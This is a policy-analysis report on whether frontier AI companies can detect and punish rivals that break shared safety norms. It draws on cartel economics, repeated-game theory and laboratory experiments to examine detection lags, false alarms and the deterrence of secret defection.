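# Can frontier AI developers detect when a rival breaks a shared norm?

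## What informal enforcement needs to know about a breach

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 they have made many promises about how they will do this, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities and holding back those that lack safeguards. Several of their leaders now also say that the field should slow down. Courts and regulators enforce only a few of these promises. The rest depend on informal enforcement, which means that when a company breaks a shared norm, its peers punish it by thinking less of it, ending their cooperation with it, or dropping the norm themselves in retaliation. Breaking the norm while others keep it is called defection.

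Peers can punish only the breaches they know about, and outsiders can't see much of what AI companies do. A training run, the computation that produces a model, happens in a private data centre. The company may then use the finished model internally before anyone outside has heard of it. Informal enforcement therefore depends a good deal on observability, the degree to which others detect a breach, identify who committed it and inform those who could respond.

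### Hobbes, Ellickson and the cheat nobody catches

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that whoever performs first under an agreement has no assurance that the other side will perform afterwards, because words alone are too weak to restrain ambition and greed. Only a common power able to punish both sides can provide that assurance. But in chapter 15 he gives a reason to keep covenants that doesn't depend on a sovereign. A character he calls the "Foole" asks why anyone should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes answers that nobody survives a state of war without allies, and allies will not take in a person who thinks it reasonable to betray them. A covenant-breaker can therefore live in society only "by the errour of them that receive him", and a sensible person does not rely on other people's errors for his safety.

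That is peer punishment by exclusion, and its weak point is that allies can shelter a traitor by mistake. They can correct the mistake if they know about the betrayal, but they have no evidence to act on if it is undiscovered. In a 1997 article on the passage, the philosopher Kinch Hoekstra distinguished a Foole who announces his principle from one who keeps quiet about it, and read Hobbes as answering mainly the first. Hobbes can still reply that the quiet Foole is gambling, but how bad the gamble is depends on the odds of discovery, which arguments about covenants can't settle.

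*Order without Law* (1991), by the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, is the best-known defence of informal order. It studies how ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, dealt with straying cattle. They rarely went to court and often misunderstood the law. They followed their own norm that owners are responsible for what their animals do, even on open range, where the law mostly didn't hold owners liable. When a neighbour ignored the norm, they kept a mental account of favours owed, then gossiped, then threatened the animals. Ellickson's general hypothesis is that members of a close-knit group develop norms that serve their joint welfare. He counts a group as close-knit when its members have power over one another and the information needed for informal control circulates easily among them. The hypothesis therefore assumes good information, which the ranchers had because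 stray cattle are easy to notice and neighbours know who owns them.

AI companies have something like the ranchers' gossip. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing his own firm's influence and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible. However, recruits can respond only to what they know about, such as a practice the company advertises, so they cannot penalise a training run that nobody has announced.

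### From breach to response

A company faces consequences for a breach only if some sign of the breach appears, somebody traces it to the company, and people who could respond find out in time for their response to matter.

Suppose five labs agree that none will use more than 100 million chip-hours a quarter for research, with no limit on chip-hours for serving customers. Lab A uses 140 million for research and records the extra 40 million as customer traffic.

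The first problem is that a breach changes very little that outsiders can see. Lab A owns the same chips and draws the same power as before. Its next model may reveal the breach if it is better than rivals expected, but a clever new training method would produce the same surprise. Rivals could therefore mistake a lab that kept to the limit for one that broke it, and punish it on a false alarm.

Rivals know which lab made a surprising model. But suppose an analyst compares chip sales with declared use across the industry and finds 40 million chip-hours unaccounted for. Any of the five labs could be responsible, or the estimate could be wrong. Even if the rivals came to suspect Lab A, they would want to know whether its leaders ordered the overrun or a team mislabelled its jobs, because most people punish deliberate violations more harshly than mistakes.

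The engineers who scheduled the jobs knew about the breach all along, and perhaps somebody in finance did too. Suppose one of them tells a friend at Lab B. Lab B can now respond, but the other three labs still don't know about the breach. If Lab B retaliates by exceeding the limit itself, they will see only Lab B defecting. To punish the breach without looking like the cheat, Lab B needs stronger evidence than a friend's word to show the other labs.

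Informal enforcement also depends on the detection lag, the time between a breach and others learning of it. Suppose the whole story comes out after nine months. By then Lab A has trained its model and is using it internally to design the next one. Rivals can shame Lab A, and it can apologise, but it keeps the head start. Late detection is a bigger problem for limits on research than for safety reporting, because the gain from breaking research limits compounds. A company that failed to publish a safety report can still publish it late, with less harm done.

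A timely response requires all four steps to succeed, so it can be unlikely even when each step is fairly likely to succeed. With hypothetical chances of 80, 70, 60 and 50 per cent, each given that the previous step succeeded, about 17 per cent of breaches would get a timely response. Whether that would deter anyone depends on the size of the gain and of the penalty, which is a question for formal models.

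### The norms in force in December 2026

All of this assumes a rule clear enough to break. In the invented case there was a number. The actual norms mostly lack one.

The oldest of them are safety frameworks, policies that state which safeguards a developer will apply at each level of model capability. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and four more joined later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve that had done so by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for holding back a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

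It is easy to check whether a company has a framework, but harder to check whether it has crossed one of its own thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, as METR quotes it, is a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Two honest testers could disagree about what counts as "meaningful". Meta undertook to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk, but Meta itself judges whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the risk can be mitigated. xAI and Magic rely more on quantitative benchmarks, which should help, but outsiders can run a benchmark only on a model they can access. OpenAI's highest threshold, "Critical", requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, so a company could break that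 rule with a model that nobody outside suspects exists.

California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write and publish a framework and to comply with it. The developer still chooses the thresholds, so a company that worries about breaking its commitments can write a vaguer framework.

The newest shared norm is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Six companies signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, whose place SpaceX takes in the White House's list of December. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that they accepted:

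- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord creates no regulatory requirement, but Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

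A rival could tell if a signatory had no auditor or no board committee, especially since the six accepted deadlines for these in December, the first being 31 December 2026. But as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, no deadline requires the auditor to finish the work. The original text also did not define adequate controls, so a company with weak ones could say in good faith that it had complied. The provision that companies should ensure their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways is more precise, and a break-in at least happens on someone else's computers, where the victim might notice it.

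The calls for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, are the vaguest of the three. In an open letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. Employees cannot bind their employers, so the letter created no commitment that a company could break. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) then proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second needs the whole industry, and parts of it need government support because certain kinds of coordination are legally difficult.

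Within days, rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both said that development must slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman also promised to follow Anthropic's lead on embedded evaluators and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

Amodei defines pacing as taking "adequate time" to align and safeguard models and letting outside evaluators confirm it. This definition sets no numerical limit, so nobody can catch a rival exceeding it. A company that releases two models in two months may have rushed them or may have finished both long before. Amodei seems aware of this, since he calls the embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment.

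His November essay, which outlines possible legislation, comes closer to a rule because it includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build its successor. To check compliance, a rival would need to know when the stronger model was ready and when it was first used on its successor, and both events take place inside the company.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

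Some developers have made their own conduct conditional on that of others. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer builds or releases a system of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

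The reasoning behind this is sensible, because one careful company's restraint adds less safety once a dangerous model is already loose in the world. But applying the clause takes a lot of knowledge. It covers systems that a rival has built and not released, so OpenAI might have to confirm something about a model it cannot access. To stay more protective than the rival, OpenAI also has to know how good the rival's safeguards are, which is harder than knowing that they are worse than its own used to be. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close in 2026 to an agreement to stress-test each other's models, but it would have covered only public models.

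Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a similar escape clause. Version 2.2, of May 2025, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic committed to delaying development if it judged both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. To judge whether it leads, Anthropic has to estimate how capable its rivals' best models are, including any they have not released. If it overrates them and wrongly concludes that it is not in the lead, it skips a delay it committed to. It can also delay when it is not in the lead, because a rival has hidden a stronger model.

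A company that makes a conditional promise needs to know what its rivals are doing, because otherwise it cannot tell what the promise requires. Mistakes can also spread. Suppose OpenAI wrongly concludes that a competitor has dropped its safeguards, and relaxes its own. A third company with a similar clause now has a real reason to relax its safeguards too, and standards fall generally even though no company had defected to begin with. OpenAI's duty to announce the change offers some protection, because the accused company can respond. That company would then have to prove that its safeguards are in place, possibly on a model it has not disclosed to anyone.

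## What formal models say when breaches are hard to see

Whether a 17 per cent chance of a timely response would worry a lab depends on what it gains by cheating and what it loses when rivals respond. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1960s, mostly in cartels. Cartel members agree to keep prices high, but each could earn more by secretly undercutting the others, and in most countries no court will enforce their agreement. AI developers with a shared norm are in a similar position.

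### When a breach pays

Suppose again that Lab A secretly exceeds an agreed limit on research chip-hours. The breach earns it an extra g every quarter until the other labs catch it, which they do with probability q in any one quarter. They then stop cooperating with it for good, and it loses v every quarter from the next one on. Lab A gives the next quarter a weight of δ compared with this one. At δ = 0.9, a dollar next quarter is worth 90 cents now.

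The penalty is v next quarter, v the quarter after that and so on, with each payment discounted once more than the one before. This series adds up to δv/(1 − δ), which is 9 when v = 1 and δ = 0.9. Lab A pays it only with probability q, so one more quarter of cheating brings in g and costs δqv/(1 − δ) on average. If nobody catches Lab A, it faces the same choice a quarter later with the same numbers. So if one quarter of cheating doesn't pay, more quarters don't pay either, and the condition for deterrence is:

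g ≤ δqv/(1 − δ)

With g = 2, v = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9q, so q must be at least 2/9, or about 0.22. The 17 per cent from the earlier example would be slightly too low if it were the chance of a response in each quarter.

Some breaches come to light on a schedule instead, for example because the company eventually releases the model. If detection is certain after L quarters, Lab A collects g for L quarters and loses v in every quarter after that. In today's value the gains are g(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) and the losses are δ^L v/(1 − δ). Setting the gains no larger than the losses and rearranging gives:

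δ^L ≥ g/(g + v)

With the same numbers, the right-hand side is 2/3. Since 0.9³ is 0.73 and 0.9⁴ is 0.66, just below 2/3, deterrence still holds with a lag of three full quarters but fails with a lag of four. In the invented case, Lab A's overrun stayed secret for nine months, which would be just short enough for deterrence to hold.

Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, derive equivalent conditions for a cartel, where g is the extra profit from undercutting the agreed price and v is the gap between cartel profits and ordinary competitive ones. They are writing for antitrust authorities, so they welcome slow and uncertain detection because it makes cartels harder to sustain. The same algebra implies that such detection also makes a safety norm harder to sustain.

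The thresholds move a lot with the inputs:

| Gain g | Penalty v | Weight δ | Lowest q that deters | Longest certain lag that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 3 quarters |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 2 quarters |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 2 quarters |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 7 quarters |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 1 quarter |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | none | none |

In the bottom row, the lab cares so little about the future that it would cheat even if rivals caught it every time within the quarter. Better monitoring therefore can't deter it, and only a larger penalty or a smaller gain from cheating could.

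In the top row, where q is 0.22, rivals take four and a half quarters on average to catch the cheat, yet a fixed lag of four quarters is already too long to deter cheating. The random lag deters better because it includes some chance of getting caught almost at once, when the penalty hurts most. A lab that knows it has a safe year is therefore harder to deter than one that might be found out next week, even if the second lab would go undetected for longer on average.

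### Alarms that are wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that compliant developers never come under suspicion. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of developers breach a norm, that 60 per cent of breaches raise an alarm, and that 10 per cent of compliant developers also raise one. Out of 1,000 developers, 50 breach the norm and 30 of those raise an alarm, as do 95 of the 950 that comply. Only 30 of the 125 alarms, or 24 per cent, are correct. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, and the figure is low mostly because compliant developers greatly outnumber those that breach the norm.

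Catching more breaches does little to make alarms more reliable. Even if every breach raised an alarm, an alarm would be right only about a third of the time. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent helps much more, raising that figure to 76 per cent even if detection doesn't improve. Requiring a second, independent alarm also helps. At the original detection and false-alarm rates, a developer that sets off both is guilty about 65 per cent of the time. Two rumours that trace back to the same engineer are not independent, so they count as one alarm.

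False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a lab that expects punishment anyway has less reason to behave. Let f be the chance per quarter that an honest lab sets off an alarm, and suppose rivals punish every alarm for good. The condition becomes:

g ≤ δ(q − f)v/(1 − δ(1 − f))

Only the difference between q and f now counts, because a developer that keeps the norm can still be accused of breaking it. The denominator is also larger, because a false alarm would probably have ended cooperation before long even if nobody had cheated. With v = 1, δ = 0.9, q = 0.6 and no false alarms, rivals could deter any gain up to 5.4, but raising f to 0.1 lowers that limit to about 2.4. To deter the original gain of 2, they would need a q of 0.52 instead of 0.22.

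Under those rules, peers would permanently exclude an honest lab after ten quarters on average. No sensible group would adopt such rules, and the literature on cartels is largely about alternatives to them.

### Secret price cuts

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated the policing of a cartel as a problem of information. He argued that once members detect a secret price cut, they match it and it stops being profitable, so enforcement consists mainly of detection. If detection is slow or patchy, the cartel has to set its price only slightly above the competitive level, so that members have little to gain by cheating. Similarly, AI developers that can't observe one another well can still keep a norm they would gain little by breaking (one with a small g in the formula), but they shouldn't expect a demanding one to last.

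Customers are a cartel's best source of information about secret discounts, because they know what they paid. Stigler calculated that if a rival hears of any one discount with probability p, it hears of at least one out of n with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 per cent, the chance of discovery is 63 per cent with 100 discounts and nearly 100 per cent with 1,000. The same formula might apply to employees who know about a breach, but it assumes that each person's chance of talking is independent of the others', and colleagues who share a manager and a confidentiality agreement are probably less independent than customers.

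Stigler noted that buyers often invent offers from rivals to get a better price, and that a cartel member caught discounting will deny it or blame a disobedient subordinate. He therefore wanted firms to watch for shifts in business, because a firm that is gaining customers it would not normally have won is probably cutting prices.

But customers move for other reasons too, so the firm has to decide how large a shift is suspicious. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which a player expects to lose about 15 rounds in 50. Losing 20 proves little, since that would happen by chance about one time in twelve. Losing 400 in 1,000 is the same rate, but it would almost never happen by chance.

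Stigler calculated how much business a cheat could take before a rival grew suspicious, setting the threshold at one standard deviation above the normal movement of buyers. If there are five sellers and each buyer has a 90 per cent chance of returning to its usual supplier, a cheat in a market of 20 buyers could gain up to 14.6 per cent of its average sales from each rival unnoticed. With 400 buyers, the figure falls to 2.6 per cent because more transactions give rivals more evidence.

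This is discouraging for AI because a developer may release only a handful of major models a year, too few for surprises with innocent causes to average out.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

A cartel that can't tell cheating from weak demand can still survive if it punishes both. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that see the market price but not one another's output. Demand varies randomly, so a low price may be due to a member overproducing or to customers buying less. The firms agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time before resuming the cartel.

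The trigger deters overproduction because extra output lowers the price and makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium, the gain from producing slightly more exactly balances the added risk of a price war, so no firm cheats. Price wars still start whenever demand falls far enough. In one of Green and Porter's illustrations, a price war has a 2.5 per cent chance of starting in any normal week and lasts ten weeks, so there is about one a year. They chose numbers close to estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s.

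The firms punish a low price even though they know nobody cheated. If they let one low price pass, each would learn that low prices carry no penalty, and overproducing would be profitable from then on. A single firm cannot do better by holding back output while the others compete, so when the firms expect a price war, they all take part in it.

A similar pact among AI developers might use public test scores. If any new model beat an agreed mark, every lab would drop its restraint for two quarters. Unlike the cartel's price war, which costs the firms some profit but benefits their customers, this suspension would bring two quarters of the racing that the pact was meant to prevent. Executives would probably also struggle to explain to their staff why they must speed up because of a breach that nobody believes happened.

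The noise limits how much restraint such a scheme can support. In the model in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (Porter, 1981), even the best choice of trigger price and punishment leaves firms producing more than would maximise their joint profit. Output stays the same or rises as firms join or demand becomes more erratic, and with very many firms it reaches the level of ordinary competition. Restraint among frontier developers is therefore easier to support because there are few of them, but harder because AI progress is unpredictable.

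Green and Porter assumed that firms can't single out a suspected cheat for punishment, because they all sell the same product at one market price. AI developers can punish one lab without punishing the rest, by refusing to share safety research with it or to hire its executives. But they first have to trace the breach to that lab.

### When each lab sees something different

Every firm in Green and Porter's model sees the same price at the same time and knows that the others see it too. But much of what AI developers know about each other is private. For example, one might have interviewed a rival's engineer, another might have heard a rumour from a chip supplier, and a third might have heard nothing.

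Private evidence makes punishment harder to organise than noise alone does. Suppose every lab expects the others to comply, and Lab B sees a sign that Lab A has broken the norm. Given that expectation, Lab B should conclude that the sign is probably a false alarm. It also has no reason to think the other labs have seen anything, so it can't expect them to join in if it punishes. In Green and Porter's model, a firm punishes because it knows the others are about to. Lab B would be acting alone and would look like the cheat, so its best course may be to do nothing. But if every lab reasons this way, private evidence never leads to punishment and the norm stops deterring anyone.

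When breaches are hard to see, the natural remedy is for the parties to tell one another what they have observed. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, studied firms that each see only their own sales, which are an imperfect signal of rivals' secret price cuts. They constructed equilibria in which the firms share their observations voluntarily, and proved folk theorems for this setting, meaning that sufficiently patient firms can sustain almost any outcome that all of them prefer to some baseline, such as permanent conflict.

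Labs may not report honestly, since one might falsely accuse a competitor to have it punished, or keep quiet about a real breach because punishing it would also hurt the lab itself. In *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Compte (1998) shows that the incentives needed to make players report truthfully can waste some of the gains from cooperation, and that delaying the reports can reduce this waste. He proves a folk theorem for three or more players and shows that two players can almost always come close to an efficient outcome.

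Delay can help because judging several quarters of evidence together produces fewer mistakes than judging it piece by piece. But it also adds to the detection lag. A cartel can tolerate this because a secret discount stops being profitable once it ends, whereas Lab A would keep its head start after its breach ended. Compte's remedy therefore suits safety reporting better than limits on research.

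Communication also raises competition law concerns. Overgaard and Møllgaard point out that antitrust authorities distrust detailed exchanges between rivals because they help firms coordinate, which is also what makes them attractive here. Five AI companies that met regularly to compare notes on one another's research would need careful legal advice, even if they discussed only safety.

In all of these models the same firms meet repeatedly, so the victim of a breach can punish it. Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) examines the case where partners keep changing and third parties have to do the punishing. In one version, people see only their own dealings. Anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating too, so cheating spreads through the community, and the prospect of that collapse keeps people honest. This requires very little information, but one misunderstanding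 can end cooperation for everyone.

In another version, each member has a public label showing whether it is in good standing. Partners treat a member with a bad label harshly without losing their own standing. Nobody needs to know the whole history, and patient members can sustain cooperation even in a large community. Labels would solve Lab B's problem, because the others could tell its retaliation from an ordinary breach. But somebody has to assign the labels accurately, and rivals have an interest in false ones.

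### Seeing what a rival can do

So far, this report has discussed the visibility of compliance, meaning whether others can tell that a lab has kept a norm. This is separate from the visibility of capability, meaning whether others can tell how good a lab's models are. An auditor could confirm that Lab A's safeguards work without revealing how strong its next model is, and a leaked test score could reveal the model's strength but not whether the safeguards work.

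The best-known argument against transparency in an AI race concerns capability. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is a success with probability s and a disaster otherwise. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

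Armstrong and colleagues then compared what the teams choose when they know different things.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, s. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The expected gain and expected loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If that value exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety.

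If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so less capable teams take more risk.

If all capabilities are public, the top team always wins, and its safety level, s, depends only on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. It chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, because a larger lead lets it take more precautions without tempting the runner-up to overtake it by cutting corners.

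Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Range of capability µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0% | 17% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Public knowledge of capabilities is dangerous here because a careless team can then win if the top two teams are close, and close races are common. When capabilities are private, a careless team can win only if every team is weak, which rapidly becomes less likely as µ grows.

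Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row, but labs constantly test their own models, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns, and either can be the safer one. In the bottom row, where enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, publicity reduces the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that people do respond to their position in a race, though a visible gap may also calm the leader.

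The model doesn't show that labs should hide whether they keep their promises. Its teams make no promises, race only once and never see one another's safety levels, so no team can punish another. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy about capabilities can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach. A later paper by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), also concerns capabilities, studying how incomplete information about rivals' differing capabilities affects what they invest in safety.

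For a pacing norm, however, the two kinds of visibility overlap. If labs have promised to advance slowly, a rival's capability is the main evidence of whether it has kept its promise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) provides the closest model of this case. Two firms choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at its own steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Pacing in this model means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

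In the relevant version of the formal model, each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys an AI model, a fixed time after building it. A firm that secretly races therefore gets a head start, which it keeps even if its rival starts racing on discovering this. If the safe pace is half of full speed and firms deploy each model a year after building it, the head start equals half a year of work at full speed.

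Fudenberg and Koh find that the detection lag matters only when the risk of disaster is intermediate. If the risk is low, racing is a firm's better choice whatever its rival does, and no amount of visibility makes pacing stable. If the risk is high enough, each firm paces for its own sake, and pacing survives even a long lag. At intermediate risk, pacing holds only up to some maximum lag, which can be very sensitive to the risk. With the profit and discount values from one of their illustrations and a constant rate of disaster, raising that rate from 0.6 to 0.9 lengthens the maximum lag about sevenfold.

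So disagreements about monitoring may stem from disagreements about how dangerous racing is. Executives who think racing could destroy their own company need little reassurance about rivals, while no number of inspectors will persuade those who consider the danger remote. The formal model implies that embedded evaluators would help, because they can report progress before deployment, which shortens the lag. But it assumes that every AI model eventually becomes public and earns its developer nothing until then. Neither assumption holds if a company keeps its best AI model for internal research, and its rivals may never observe its lead directly.

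*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, finds a case in which faster news does harm. In its model, each firm can stop for good, and its rival learns of this only after a random delay. The delay hides restraint, so this is a model of how visible compliance is. If news travels slowly, stopping first is unattractive because the rival will race on for a long time before it responds. Both firms may then race until disaster, which couldn't happen in the model with instant news. In one example, this can happen whenever the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. If news is fast, the firms overshoot the stopping point by only a short time on average.

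Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. If each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop, they can still agree to stop together on a fixed date, because the danger in this example is very high. The agreement works if news of whether the other has stopped takes longer than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. With a shorter delay, each firm would rather wait briefly and check that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first and letting the rival follow becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.56. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore leave both firms worse off. The exact numbers mean little outside the example, but the temptation to let the other side go first is familiar from most disarmament talks.

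### What the models take for granted

Nearly all the results about punishment depend on a long future, because the threat of lost cooperation works when there are many quarters left in which to lose it. Some people in AI expect the contest to end, with one company gaining a decisive lead or governments taking control. Suppose Lab A puts the chance of that at 20 per cent in any quarter, and thinks that neither gains nor penalties will matter afterwards. Its effective δ drops from 0.9 to 0.72, and the detection probability needed to deter it rises from 0.22 to 0.78. If everyone knew the final quarter in advance, the threat would fail in that quarter because there would be no later cooperation left to withhold. It would then fail in the quarter before, and so on back to the present.

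These models also assume that payoffs stay roughly constant. Green and Porter list a stable industry as the first condition for their model. In AI, however, the gain from breaking a research limit can compound. If g starts at 2 and grows by 50 per cent a quarter, the longest detection lag that still deters a breach falls from three quarters to two. A head start that survives discovery also reduces the effective penalty. If it is worth 0.5 a quarter forever, it offsets half of v, and the required q doubles to 0.44. If it is worth as much as v, even certain detection would not deter a breach.

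Finally, the models assume that everybody agrees on what counts as a breach. Whether a firm gave a secret discount is a matter of fact, but even observers with complete access to a company could honestly disagree about whether it kept a promise of adequate controls or adequate time. Suppose they would condemn 60 per cent of real breaches and 10 per cent of companies that acted in good faith. These are the error rates from the false-alarm example, and they have the same effect on deterrence, even though nothing was hidden. A more precise rule could correct these errors, but inspectors would not.

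## Evidence from laboratory games, cartels and arms control

The formal models describe players who calculate perfectly. Experimenters can test how real people behave by paying them to play the same games, and can make a breach harder to see while keeping everything else the same. Nobody can run such experiments on companies or states, so the evidence about them is historical. The closest cases are price-fixing cartels and arms treaties, where rivals had to police an agreement without a court.

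### When players see only noisy signals

Most of the experiments use a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player earns more in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. After every round the computer ends the game with a fixed probability, so nobody knows which round will be the last.

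Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared three kinds of information. Some pairs saw each other's moves exactly ("perfect" monitoring). In other pairs, both players saw the same noisy signal of each move ("public"). In the rest, each player saw only a noisy signal of the partner's move and didn't know what the partner had seen ("private"). Lab B is in roughly this position when it hears a rumour about Lab A. The figures come from the study's 2015 working paper, for which 206 people played at New York University. The noisy signals were wrong 10 per cent of the time, and games lasted about ten rounds. The cooperation rates in the first two columns are for the last four games of each session, when the players had some experience.

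| Monitoring | Cooperation in round one | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | Estimated share of lenient strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 65% | 46% | 41% | 33% |
| Public | 73% | 58% | 55% | 48% |
| Private | 61% | 46% | 47% | 51% |

Across all rounds, people cooperated more with noisy public signals than with perfect information. The cooperation rate under private monitoring didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

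That is surprising because, in theory, private monitoring is by far the hardest case. Any equilibrium with some cooperation requires the players to randomise with finely tuned probabilities. Noise in public signals should also hurt players who punish strictly. If two honest players both stop cooperating permanently after the first bad signal, they face a 19 per cent chance of a false alarm in each round and collect only about 37 per cent of the gain from constant cooperation.

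Players avoided this by being lenient, meaning they did not punish a single bad signal. Some waited for two or three in a row before punishing. Under private monitoring, about a fifth of players seem to have kept a running tally of good and bad signals and defected when the balance turned negative.

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 participants play a game in which the computer sometimes reversed their chosen moves. Partners saw the resulting move but not the intended one, so they had to judge whether a defection was deliberate or accidental. In the version where cooperation paid best, people cooperated 78 per cent of the time with no errors, 82 per cent when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, and 59 per cent when it reversed one in eight. Only the higher error rate measurably reduced cooperation. After a partner's first defection,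 players kept cooperating 42 per cent of the time with no errors, 77 per cent at the lower error rate and 66 per cent at the higher one. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to FORRT's replication atlas.

Whether players cooperate more or less than theory predicts depends on the noise. Theory mostly sets an upper limit, since permanent defection is always an equilibrium too. An earlier experiment, *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy* (Aoyagi and Frechette, 2009), found that players earned less than the theoretical maximum when noise was low and more than the maximum when it was high. In the one version of Fudenberg and colleagues' game where theory allows no cooperation, people still cooperated 32 per cent of the time.

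Leniency can be exploited, though. A few participants told Fudenberg and colleagues that they had cooperated at first and then defected, hoping that their partners would blame chance. This strategy was too rare to show up in the statistical estimates, but a patient cheat has good reason to try something like it. Against a partner who retaliates only after two defections in a row, a player who defects every other round earns more than one who is equally lenient. In the laboratory, an unpunished first defection costs the victim a few cents. A developer that breaks a norm limiting research may need to do so only once, because its head start can outlast the discovery of the breach.

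### Better evidence and more talk

Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested whether better detection increases cooperation, using signals of the other player's move that were wrong 20 per cent of the time. In one treatment, the two players' signals always matched if both had made the same move. A mismatch therefore proved that one of them had defected, and a player who had cooperated knew it was the other. This exposed a lone defector 68 per cent of the time. In the control treatment, the signals were independent, so they could not prove that anyone had defected.

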